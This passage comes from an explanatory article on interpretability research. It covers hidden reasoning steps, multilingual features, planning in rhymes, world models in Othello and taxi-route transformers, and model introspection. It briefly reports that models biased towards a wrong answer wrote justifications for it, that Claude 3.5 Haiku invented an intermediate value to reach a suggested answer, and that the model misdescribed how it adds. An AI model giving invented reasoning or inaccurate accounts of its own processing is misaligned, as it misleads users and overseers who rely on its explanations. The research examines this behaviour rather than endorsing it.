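To test the longer route, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited one group of features at a time. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for saying a capital, and the model named the capital of another state. Inhibiting the features for saying a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

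The researchers then swapped Texas for California. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" to find a set of California features. When they activated these in the original prompt and suppressed the Texas features, the model answered "Sacramento", which it could hardly have memorised as the answer for a sentence about Dallas. The prompt still contained "Dallas", so the shortcut should still have favoured "Austin", but the California features outweighed it. Because the researchers set the strength of those features, the swap doesn't show how much each route contributes in a normal run. Replacing Texas with places that aren't US states also worked in some cases, but required a stronger intervention.

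The two-step route is probably not unique to Claude. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, the circuits for this kind of reasoning in Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller open model from Google, look similar. (The later discussion of self-report returns to unwritten steps like "Texas", with evidence from the Jacobian lens.)

### The same steps in three languages

A multilingual model can use some of the same intermediate steps in different languages, rather than a separate circuit for each. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and the three graphs were very similar. Features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, while other features tracked the language and selected the right word for "large". The shared part of the graphs had 27 features, of which 20 were active on all three prompts, but only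 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning.

The researchers could change the relation, the word and the language separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in all three languages. The switch happened at about four times the features' normal activation in every language, although the interventions used up to six times. Replacing "small" with "hot", also with features from English, produced the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt. When they replaced the features that track the language, the model gave the same answer in a different language.

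Lindsey and colleagues measured how common shared features are, using paragraphs on many topics and their translations. For each pair of translations, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in at least one, and compared the result with that for unrelated paragraphs. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were more specific to one language. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more features across languages than a smaller model, particularly between Chinese and the two European languages, which don't share its script.

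English still has a special status. The shared features for "large" often promote the English word more directly, while other languages depend more on additional features for saying a word in that language. This may help explain why some earlier studies concluded that models work in English internally, while others found multilingual representations. The features for opposites turn "small" into "large" partly by changing where attention heads attend, an important step that the graphs leave out.

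### Why next-word training can reward planning

The training objective adds up the errors on all the tokens in a text:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

The activations at token $s$ influence the prediction of the next token and can also influence every later prediction, because later tokens can attend to them. Training therefore adjusts the computation at $s$ partly according to errors in much later predictions. For example, a computation at the newline in a poem lowers the total loss if it makes the rhyme at the end of the next line easier to predict, even if it doesn't help predict that line's first word.

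Looking ahead can also help with the next word, because people often have a later word in mind when they write. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* includes the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. In an example with invented numbers, a model that gives "an" a probability of 0.15, because "a" is more common in English, has a loss of $-\ln 0.15 = 1.9$ on that token. A model that has already identified the noun might give "an" a probability of 0.9 and have a loss of only 0.1.

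But planning takes up capacity. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they have exhausted simpler ways to reduce their loss, which would explain why larger models plan more. The usual training procedure also weakens the incentive to plan. Even if the model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it, so the model doesn't have to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning on text the model has written removes this help, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that it may push models to plan more.

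### Does the result hold for other models?

Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku because the company has not released the model's weights or the transcoder. Several groups have instead looked for planning in open models. Their results differ, partly because they define planning differently.

Hanna and Ameisen say a model is planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that both causes it to produce that word (forward planning) and shapes the words in between so that they lead up to it (backward planning). It isn't enough for a probe to predict the later word. If a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict many future tokens, but counting by twos doesn't require planning. A model might also represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", but this representation probably doesn't help produce the next word, "is".

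By this standard, the researchers found simple planning in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. On the accountant prompt and others like it, the 14-billion-parameter model usually produced "an" where it was needed, while the two smallest models always produced "a". The larger model had features for the planned noun at the word "is", and ablating them made "an" less likely. Where a model had failed, amplifying such features to five times their normal activation made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Some smaller models evidently represented the later word but didn't use it to choose the word before it. For example, they could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

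Couplets gave weaker evidence of planning. Near the end of the second line, the larger Qwen3 models attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve its rhyming sound. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for that rhyme there and amplified those for a different one. The larger models then ended their lines with the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for ordinary rhymes, so these features control the ending. They then removed the last word from both the original and the altered lines and had the model complete each one while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the altered lines did not lead up to it any better than the originals did. This is close to the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected from Claude.

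Maar and colleagues nevertheless describe planning as universal in language models. They tested 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's activations on new prompts. In one example, Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering. When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The wording changed several words before the rhyme.

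They also deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second line, then had the model supply the missing word. It chose the original rhyme more often than chance, although nothing in the prompt indicated a poem. When the second line had been written under steering, the model chose the new rhyme at a similar rate. This is better evidence of backward planning than a changed ending alone. But some words that rhyme with "light", such as "night" and "bright", are also related to it in meaning, so the averaged activations may carry a topic as well as a sound. Some of the intermediate words could then come from the topic, without any plan for the rhyme.

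### Where does the plan reside?

Changing the last word of the first line is a poor test of planning, because a model that doesn't plan would also use that word when it reached the rhyme. Changing the activations at the newline is a better test, because the newline has no rhyme of its own. If this redirects the next line, the model must have copied information about the rhyme to the newline.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested this with probes and patching on 14 open models. Probes could read the coming rhyme from the newline in the larger models. To see whether the models used it, Ma and Rui copied activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. For instance, they took activations from a line that ended in "fear" and patched them into the same line ending in "fright". The table gives the percentage of completions that switched to the new rhyme when they patched all layers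 at one position:

| Model | Patch at last word | Patch at newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma 3 27B made much use of the rhyme at the newline. In its early layers, patching the last word worked and patching the newline did not, but this reversed around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads, which carry the rhyme from the last word to the newline. Size alone can't explain the difference between models, since Llama 3.1 70B is more than twice as large. The rhyme's presence at the newline can't explain it either, because the probes also found it there in models that didn't use it. The percentages come from only five pairs of prompts, but Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the newline worked well in Gemma 3 27B, and in Gemma 2 9B, a model Ma and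 Rui did not test.

The smallest models show no sign of a plan at the newline. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the steering experiment on four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. He injected a feature for a word such as "around" at the newline, then let the model write the next line. In Gemma 2 2B, "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end did not change to match it. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends with the poem's original rhyme.

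Jacopin chose his features by the words they promote, so he might have missed features that represent a plan in some other way. He therefore also replaced the newline's entire state in Gemma 2 2B with the state from a poem that differed only in the last word of the preceding line. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could be due to chance. He thinks this limits where the result for Claude applies but doesn't refute it, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably far larger.

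The findings on Claude also come from selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues present them as existence proofs, and their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The rhyme experiments on open models suggest that only some models plan a whole line, whereas choosing "an" to fit a noun one word ahead is more common. When Maar and colleagues steered 23 models towards a different noun, the choice between "a" and "an" shifted in all of them.

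There is less direct evidence about models that write long chains of reasoning. Maar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers biased a model towards a wrong answer and the model then wrote reasoning that led to it. The same happened with newer reasoning models. Maar and colleagues interpret this as planning, because the model must have had the answer in some form before it wrote the justification. Lindsey and colleagues traced one such case inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model had worked backwards from a suggested answer to invent an intermediate value. The experiments on open models tested only couplets and short answers, so they do not show how far ahead a model plans when it writes pages of reasoning.

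## Do models learn how a world works, or a collection of shortcuts?

A world model is an internal state that tracks the situation behind the data and that the network uses to produce its outputs. Researchers need evidence of both the tracking and the use, because a probe may detect information that the network does not use, and good outputs may come from shortcuts that happen to work on the training data. Most of the evidence comes from small transformers trained on board games, taxi routes or planetary orbits, where researchers know the true situation exactly and can compare it with the network's internal state.

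### A board read from a list of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on games of Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The training data contained only the moves of each game, listed in order as squares such as F5 or D6. It did not describe the board, the colours of the discs or the rules, and the disc on a square can change colour many times during a game.

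The main version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, so it learned to make legal moves rather than winning ones. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another version without any games that began with C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

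They then trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20 per cent, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got the error down to 1.7 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent on the untrained network. A powerful probe could in principle work out the board from the moves by itself, but it should then have done well on the untrained network too.

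To test whether the network uses the board, they changed it. If $p(x)$ is the probe's reading of the activations $x$, and $B'$ is the real board with one square altered, they repeatedly nudged the activations in the direction that brings the reading closer to $B'$:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the probe's error and $\alpha$ the size of the step. Later layers partly restored the original board from information that the edit had not reached, so the researchers repeated the edit layer by layer. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edits reduced the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones, from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could reach, with an average of 0.06 errors, and the network can't have memorised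 replies to those.

### Mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc according to whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. Linear probes could then read the board with up to 99.6 per cent accuracy.

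A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let $m$ be 1 for a disc of the current player and −1 for one of the opponent's, and let $s$ be 1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. The colour of the disc is then

$$c = s \cdot m$$

A linear probe can only add its inputs with fixed weights, so it cannot compute the product of $s$ and $m$ even if the network represents both. A probe for colour can still recognise empty squares, which make up about half the board on average. If it got all of these right and guessed the other half at random, it would score about 75 per cent, almost exactly what the colour probes scored.

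The network doesn't need to distinguish black from white, since the rules are the same for both players. It was natural to look for the two colours because they are what a person watching a game sees. The new labels also made editing simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, Nanda and colleagues only had to add the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream, which left 0.10 errors on average. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, recreated the linear probes and also reported near-perfect edits.

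But the network doesn't seem to always work out the board before the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may have a simpler way to find them. It still uses the board at that stage, because its predictions changed to match edits to its internal board almost perfectly.

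### Many local rules behind one board

A person would update the board after every move. Othello-GPT can't, because it has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. Each layer can use what earlier layers computed for previous moves, but not the boards that resulted from those moves, which only later layers compute. The model therefore has to work out the current board in a few steps from partly processed information.

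In 2024, researchers supervised by Nanda looked for the procedure and found many rules, each concerning only a small part of the board. For example, when someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, but it is wrong if B4 or C4 was not the opponent's disc, and other rules then have to correct the error in later layers. So the probability that the probe assigned to a given square went up and down from layer to layer before it settled.

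The group found something similar in how the model gets from the state of the board to the legal moves. Each of 1,036 local patterns makes some move legal. One example is a row of opposing discs with an empty square at one end and the player's own disc at the other. For about 75 per cent of these patterns, the later layers had a neuron that was active almost exactly when that pattern, or one of a few others for the same move, was on the board. The activity of other neurons depended mostly on how many moves had been played, which helps predict legal moves because corners and edges are rarely available early in the game.

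Othello-GPT can have both a readable board and a collection of rules because one set of rules fills in the board and another uses it to predict moves. Editing the board therefore changes the predicted moves, however the network filled it in. By the definition above, Othello-GPT has a world model, but it seems to lack a general algorithm for working out which discs flip, one that would apply equally to A4 and to G7. The researchers could not rule out that such an algorithm exists alongside the rules, but thought it unlikely.

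The rules may also be less crude than "shortcut" suggests. Even with one general test for trapped discs, a transformer would need to run it separately for every square and direction, so a large set of local rules could be close to the best it can do in eight layers. Researchers also found heuristics in language models' arithmetic, where it is similarly unclear when a collection of rules amounts to an algorithm.

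### Good directions from an impossible map

A network can choose legal moves without knowing much about the situation. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, someone who picks a column at random without looking will make a legal move in over 99 per cent of positions. To test for a world model, we need to look further ahead than the next move.

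Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route gave a start, a destination and directions such as north or south-west. One model learned from shortest routes, a second from random walks and a third from slightly varied shortest routes. The models did very well on the usual measures. Nearly all the predicted turns were legal, a probe could read the current intersection over 90 per cent of the time, and 97 per cent of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. On the tests below, however, the first and third models did about equally badly.

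The new test used two different routes to the same intersection, with the same final destination. The same continuations should be possible from there, however the taxi arrived. A perfect model would score 1. The model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50.

The researchers also tried to draw the map that the models' directions imply. An algorithm started with the true intersections and added streets only when a generated route required them, keeping to real streets wherever it could. The random-walk model's map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers to cross the streets below. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the number of errors alone can't explain the strange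 streets in the model's map.

Finally, they forced the taxi off its route. At every turn there was some chance that a random legal turn would replace the model's choice, and the model then had to continue from wherever it was. The table shows the percentage of routes that remained valid:

| Training data | No detours | 1% chance | 10% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
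| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest routes in the training data have about 40 tokens each. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of such routes would include one, and about a third failed. It seems that one wrong turn was usually enough to make this model fail. The random-walk model was far more robust, although with a 75 per cent chance of a detour, its score fell to 51 when the researchers made every detour the turn that the model considered least likely.

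Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games did well, and produced nearly perfect games whatever moves the researchers forced on it. The version trained on about 110,000 championship games did poorly, and failed as soon as the game departed from its own choices. Yet nonlinear probes had read the board from this version too, with an error rate of 9.4 per cent at best. So a network may handle unusual positions badly even when a probe can read most of the board from it.

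### Orbits without gravity

In physics there is a famous example of good prediction without the underlying law. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to falling objects and much else:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law of gravitation. They trained one on simulated solar systems until it could predict orbits accurately, including in systems it had not seen. Then they trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A few examples should have been enough if the model had already organised its knowledge around Newton's law, but its force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for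 a formula that fit those predictions, they got a different nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems.

This is an instance of a more general test, which they call an inductive bias probe. It differs from the probes described so far, because it examines how a model generalises from a small new data set and doesn't read its activations. For a board game, the researchers give every position an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, train the model on a few labelled games and see how it labels the rest. They repeat this with many sets of labels. If $\hat{m}(x)$ is the label that the model gives to a list of moves $x$, the two scores are

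$$P\left(\hat{m}(x) = \hat{m}(x') \mid \text{same position}\right)$$

$$1 - P\left(\hat{m}(x) = \hat{m}(x') \mid \text{different positions}\right)$$

Both measures are necessary, since a model that labels everything 0 would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second. In Othello, the models tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves.

The test is demanding, and a model can fail it for several reasons. A model can predict an orbit without computing a force, so one with an accurate Keplerian description of orbits might fail too. The further training could also use different parts of the network from those that predict orbits. But this is still the relevant test for people who hope to use such models for scientific discovery, because they want knowledge that transfers to new questions.

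### The same picture from two networks

All these tests try to infer something about a network's organisation from its behaviour, which has limits even when the outputs are perfect. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared small networks that each draw a single picture, computing each pixel's colour from its position. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by selecting the ones they liked. The researchers trained others in the ordinary way to draw the same pictures. The two kinds of network produced almost identical outputs but differed internally. In the bred network for a skull, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth. Similar changes in the trained network tended to distort the picture in ways that didn't correspond to any part of a skull.

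They call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in several unconnected places, and entangled because each of those places also affects unrelated things. They hypothesise that large models trained in the ordinary way are organised like this too, which would make it harder for them to generalise and to learn new things. The experiments covered only tiny networks with one picture each, so the claim remains a conjecture for language models.

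### A faithful map and a lost taxi

Strange outputs might still come from a sound mechanism. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map of Manhattan inside the random-walk taxi model. For each intersection, they averaged the model's activations when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average. On new routes, the resulting directions in activation space identified 99.6 per cent of intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy.

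The model also uses these directions. In one experiment, the researchers subtracted the direction for the taxi's real position and added the direction for another intersection next to the destination. The model then chose the turn that leads from the new position to the destination in 93 per cent of 200 test cases, compared with 8 per cent when they used random intersections and none without an edit. The evidence for streets was somewhat less clear. When the researchers inserted an intersection and a turn, the direction for the correct next intersection increased the most for 77 per cent of streets. The model also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a circular representation of which way the destination lies. Without it, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached a distant destination.

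Beckmann and colleagues attribute the impossible map implied by the model's turn-by-turn directions to superposition. The model represents each of 4,516 intersections as a direction in its activations, and most of the variation among these directions fits into 244 dimensions, so they overlap heavily. The angle between an intersection's direction and the most similar other direction averages 48°. Since cos 48° = 0.67, the most similar intersection typically receives two thirds of the signal that the real one does. When the signal is strong, the right intersection is still the most active. The signal weakens when the taxi has made many turns and is still far from its goal, which almost never happened in training. With enough noise, a wrong intersection then becomes the most active, and the model chooses a turn that would be legal there.

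Such slips are usually harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions. If the model confuses two of them, its next turn will probably still be legal, and it can recover its position from the activations of earlier turns. The taxi model has a detailed map even though it groups positions by their legal next moves, so the same grouping in the Othello model may not be the substitute for a world model that it appeared to be.

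Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes from the test in which two routes lead to one intersection. The model failed the test on 94 pairs, but in all 146 it represented the correct intersection at the end of both routes. Its errors came later, during long continuations. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position after each turn, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the share of successful routes under forced detours rose from 63 to 72 per cent.

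More than a quarter of the detour routes still fail, so either the model has problems besides losing its place or the repair was imperfect. The two studies also use different standards. Vafa and colleagues count the map as recovered only if the model allows every valid route and no others, and the model still fails that test. A passenger would care more about this standard. Beckmann and colleagues ask whether the model contains an accurate map that influences its turns, and it does.

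### What better training changes

The defence does not apply to the models trained on shortest routes. With the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13 per cent of intersections in one and 17 per cent in the other. Both still had a working goal compass, so they apparently learned which way to head without learning the streets in much detail, which would explain why they did so well until something pushed them off course. Unlike random walks, shortest routes seldom show what happens after a wrong turn. The two versions of Othello-GPT differ in the same way, although the championship version also had far fewer games to learn from.

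A random-walk model less than a quarter as wide as the large one stayed on real streets in 96.7 per cent of routes, compared with 91.5 per cent for the large model, and handled detours better. Its map was about as good, but it lost track of its position less often. Beckmann and colleagues got slightly better results by training a model to predict both the next turn and its own next internal state.

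Some evidence also comes from language models. Vafa and colleagues gave eight of them puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, the models often gave different answers for each set about which further clues were possible, and GPT-4 scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. Llama 3 scored 0.25 with 70 billion parameters and 0.18 with 8 billion. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

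*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure on orbits to how the model received its data. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, with nothing to indicate which bins were close together. The model had to learn this from examples and did so only roughly. A linear read-out of its embeddings accounted for 86 per cent of the variance in the true coordinates, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, the model can't compute the distance $r$ or the force, which depends on $r^2$.

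In smaller experiments on simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that the unexplained share of the variance followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of bins. By this formula, doubling the bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Making the embeddings longer helped only up to about eight dimensions.

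They therefore replaced the bins with continuous coordinates, and added noise during training so that the model would learn to tolerate its own small errors. The resulting transformer fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. To get from there to Newton, they restricted how far back the model could look. Under Newton's laws, the last two positions are enough to estimate the next one if the time step $\Delta t$ is short:

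$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} - GM\,\frac{\vec{r}_t}{\|\vec{r}_t\|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun, whose mass is $M$. A model that sees a long stretch of the orbit can fit an ellipse and extend it. One that sees only the most recent positions has too little of the curve to fit an ellipse, and Liu and colleagues report that it developed representations of the force instead. The result shows that an ordinary transformer can learn something like Newton's law, but the researchers knew in advance that only the recent past matters. In an unfamiliar field, nobody could be sure which restriction to impose.

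## How much of its own processing can a model report?

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it answered that it had carried the 1. But the attribution graph had shown two parallel paths and no carrying.

The model's explanation of how it adds probably comes from its training data, which contains many explanations of addition, nearly all by people who carry digits. A model that predicts such text well will learn to reproduce the standard explanation. It learns to do the addition itself separately, by whatever method its layers can carry out, and nobody writes descriptions of that method. The training objective also doesn't compare the explanation with the activations that produced the sum. The model may still have access to that information, because when it writes the explanation, it can attend to the tokens where it worked out the sum. But it doesn't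 need it to write what a person would write.

People make similar mistakes about themselves. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study that asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe why they acted, so they settle on a plausible cause. As evidence, they pointed out that outsiders who had only heard about an experiment tended to give the same reasons as the participants. Claude's account of addition could also have come from an outsider who knew how people add but had never looked inside the model.

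In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) mention the addition result alongside several examples of faulty human introspection, but add that people do have introspective access, mainly to slow, step-by-step thought. Language models might have a similar divide between what they can and can't report.

### Injecting a concept

To test this, researchers need an internal state that they know in advance and that the model can't guess from the text. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic created such states in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded a model's activations when it was asked to talk about a word, then subtracted the average for many other words to get a direction for that word's concept. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, added the direction to them in some trials,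 and asked whether the model noticed anything.

To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before it named the concept. Otherwise, it could have inferred the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 control trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, and this didn't make the model more likely to say yes.

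Later work made the result look less impressive. In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), Hahami, Jain and Sinha got the same 20 per cent from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, but its performance collapsed when they varied the question, for example by asking it to pick the concept from a list. The model was better at judging how strong an injection was, with up to 70 per cent accuracy on a four-point scale. So it may detect a disturbance in its activations without reliable access to what was injected.

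### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for all the states that a model could put into words, rather than testing whether it can report a given state. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from 2025.

Their method is called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Here the input is the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. A small change to it spreads through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream at the same token and, through attention, at later tokens $t'$. Some of these effects are peculiar to the prompt, so the researchers average them over token positions and a thousand text samples:

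$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The result is one matrix per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps, rescaling and the final matrix $W_U$:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

This produces a ranked list of the tokens that the activation makes more likely, now or later, in an average context. Averaging across contexts separates the model's general readiness to mention something from how it uses that thing in a particular text.

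The older logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens in which $J_\ell$ leaves the activation unchanged. It works well in late layers but often returns meaningless fragments in earlier ones, which represent things differently. Gurnee and colleagues compared the two lenses on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step that the model doesn't write. The Jacobian lens found the step more reliably in all six, although the margin was modest in two. It is worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token, but that doesn't matter when the aim is to find what the model leaves unwritten.

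Each row of $W_U J_\ell$, called a J-lens vector, is a direction for one token. There are more tokens than dimensions, so enough of these vectors could reconstruct any activation. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of sums of a small number of J-lens vectors, typically up to 25. Defined this way, the J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations.

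The lens can only name concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also returns an unstructured list, so if "spider" and "legs" both appear, the list doesn't show how the model relates them. The researchers can't make sense of some lists, including nearly all of those from the first third of the layers.

### Swapping silent words

Gurnee and colleagues took five properties from research on human consciousness. People can report what they are conscious of, control it to some extent, reason with it and apply it to many tasks, while most of the brain's processing goes on without it. The researchers tested whether the J-space has the same properties, mostly by exchanging one word for another. If the columns of $V$ are the J-lens vectors for the two words, they measure how much of each the activation contains and swap the amounts:

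$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which recovers the two amounts, and $\sigma$ swaps them. With made-up numbers, an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" loses 2.5 units of "spider" and gains 2.5 of "ant". The rest of the activation stays the same.

Researchers tested reporting by having the model think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was high on the lens's list just before the model gave that answer, and when they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" in the model's processing, it answered "Rugby". This result is partly built in, because the lens selects directions for their effect on words. For a fairer test, the researchers took concept directions found by Lindsey's method and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. At equal strength, swapping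 the J-space parts brought the new word into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainders. The remainders' small effect disappeared when the researchers kept the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

They also adapted the injection experiment. Without injecting anything, they began the model's answer with a claim to have detected an injected thought, and the most likely next word was "elephant". The lens had already shown "elephant" while the model was reading the question, so the report of an injection was false but still reflected something in the activations. When they injected "lightning" during the question, the model named lightning, and it named the injected concept in most trials. This rate isn't comparable with Lindsey's 20 per cent because the models, prompts and injected directions all differ.

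To test the model's control over its processing, the researchers asked it to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", though neither word was in the copied text. The model was much worse at suppressing a concept. When the researchers told it not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the concept appeared in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93 per cent of trials and "damn" in 82 per cent, compared with 17 and 30 per cent in the base model, before its training as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret these words as a sign of self-monitoring, but acknowledge that the words could be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure to follow it.

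To test reasoning, the researchers used prompts with an unwritten step, like Texas in the sentence about Dallas. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the matching answer in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers did, so the model seems to use the animal before it has the number. This is evidence against the possibility that the swap works only because the direction for "ant" already contains some "6". In a rhyming couplet, swapping the planned word "fight" for "light" also changed the word before the rhyme, turning "coming fight" into "morning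 light".

The lens also shows the result of each step in longer calculations. For $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers in Opus 4.5. The list doesn't show how the model got 21 from 4 and 17, so a model could report every word in its J-space correctly and still be wrong about whether it had carried a digit.

Swapping "France" for "China" changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia, which suggests that several later computations read the same representation. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, features this example prominently, but most other swaps worked less well. In a test with countries, months, animals and number words, swaps produced the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries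 and poorly for number words. Most failures involved concepts that were already weak in the J-space before the swap. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

### What goes on without the J-space

Much of the model's processing didn't depend on the J-space. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model Spanish passages and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the language as French, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in it. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. "Spanish" had been on the list in all these tasks, including those the swap didn't affect, so, as with a probe, finding a word there doesn't prove that the model is using it.

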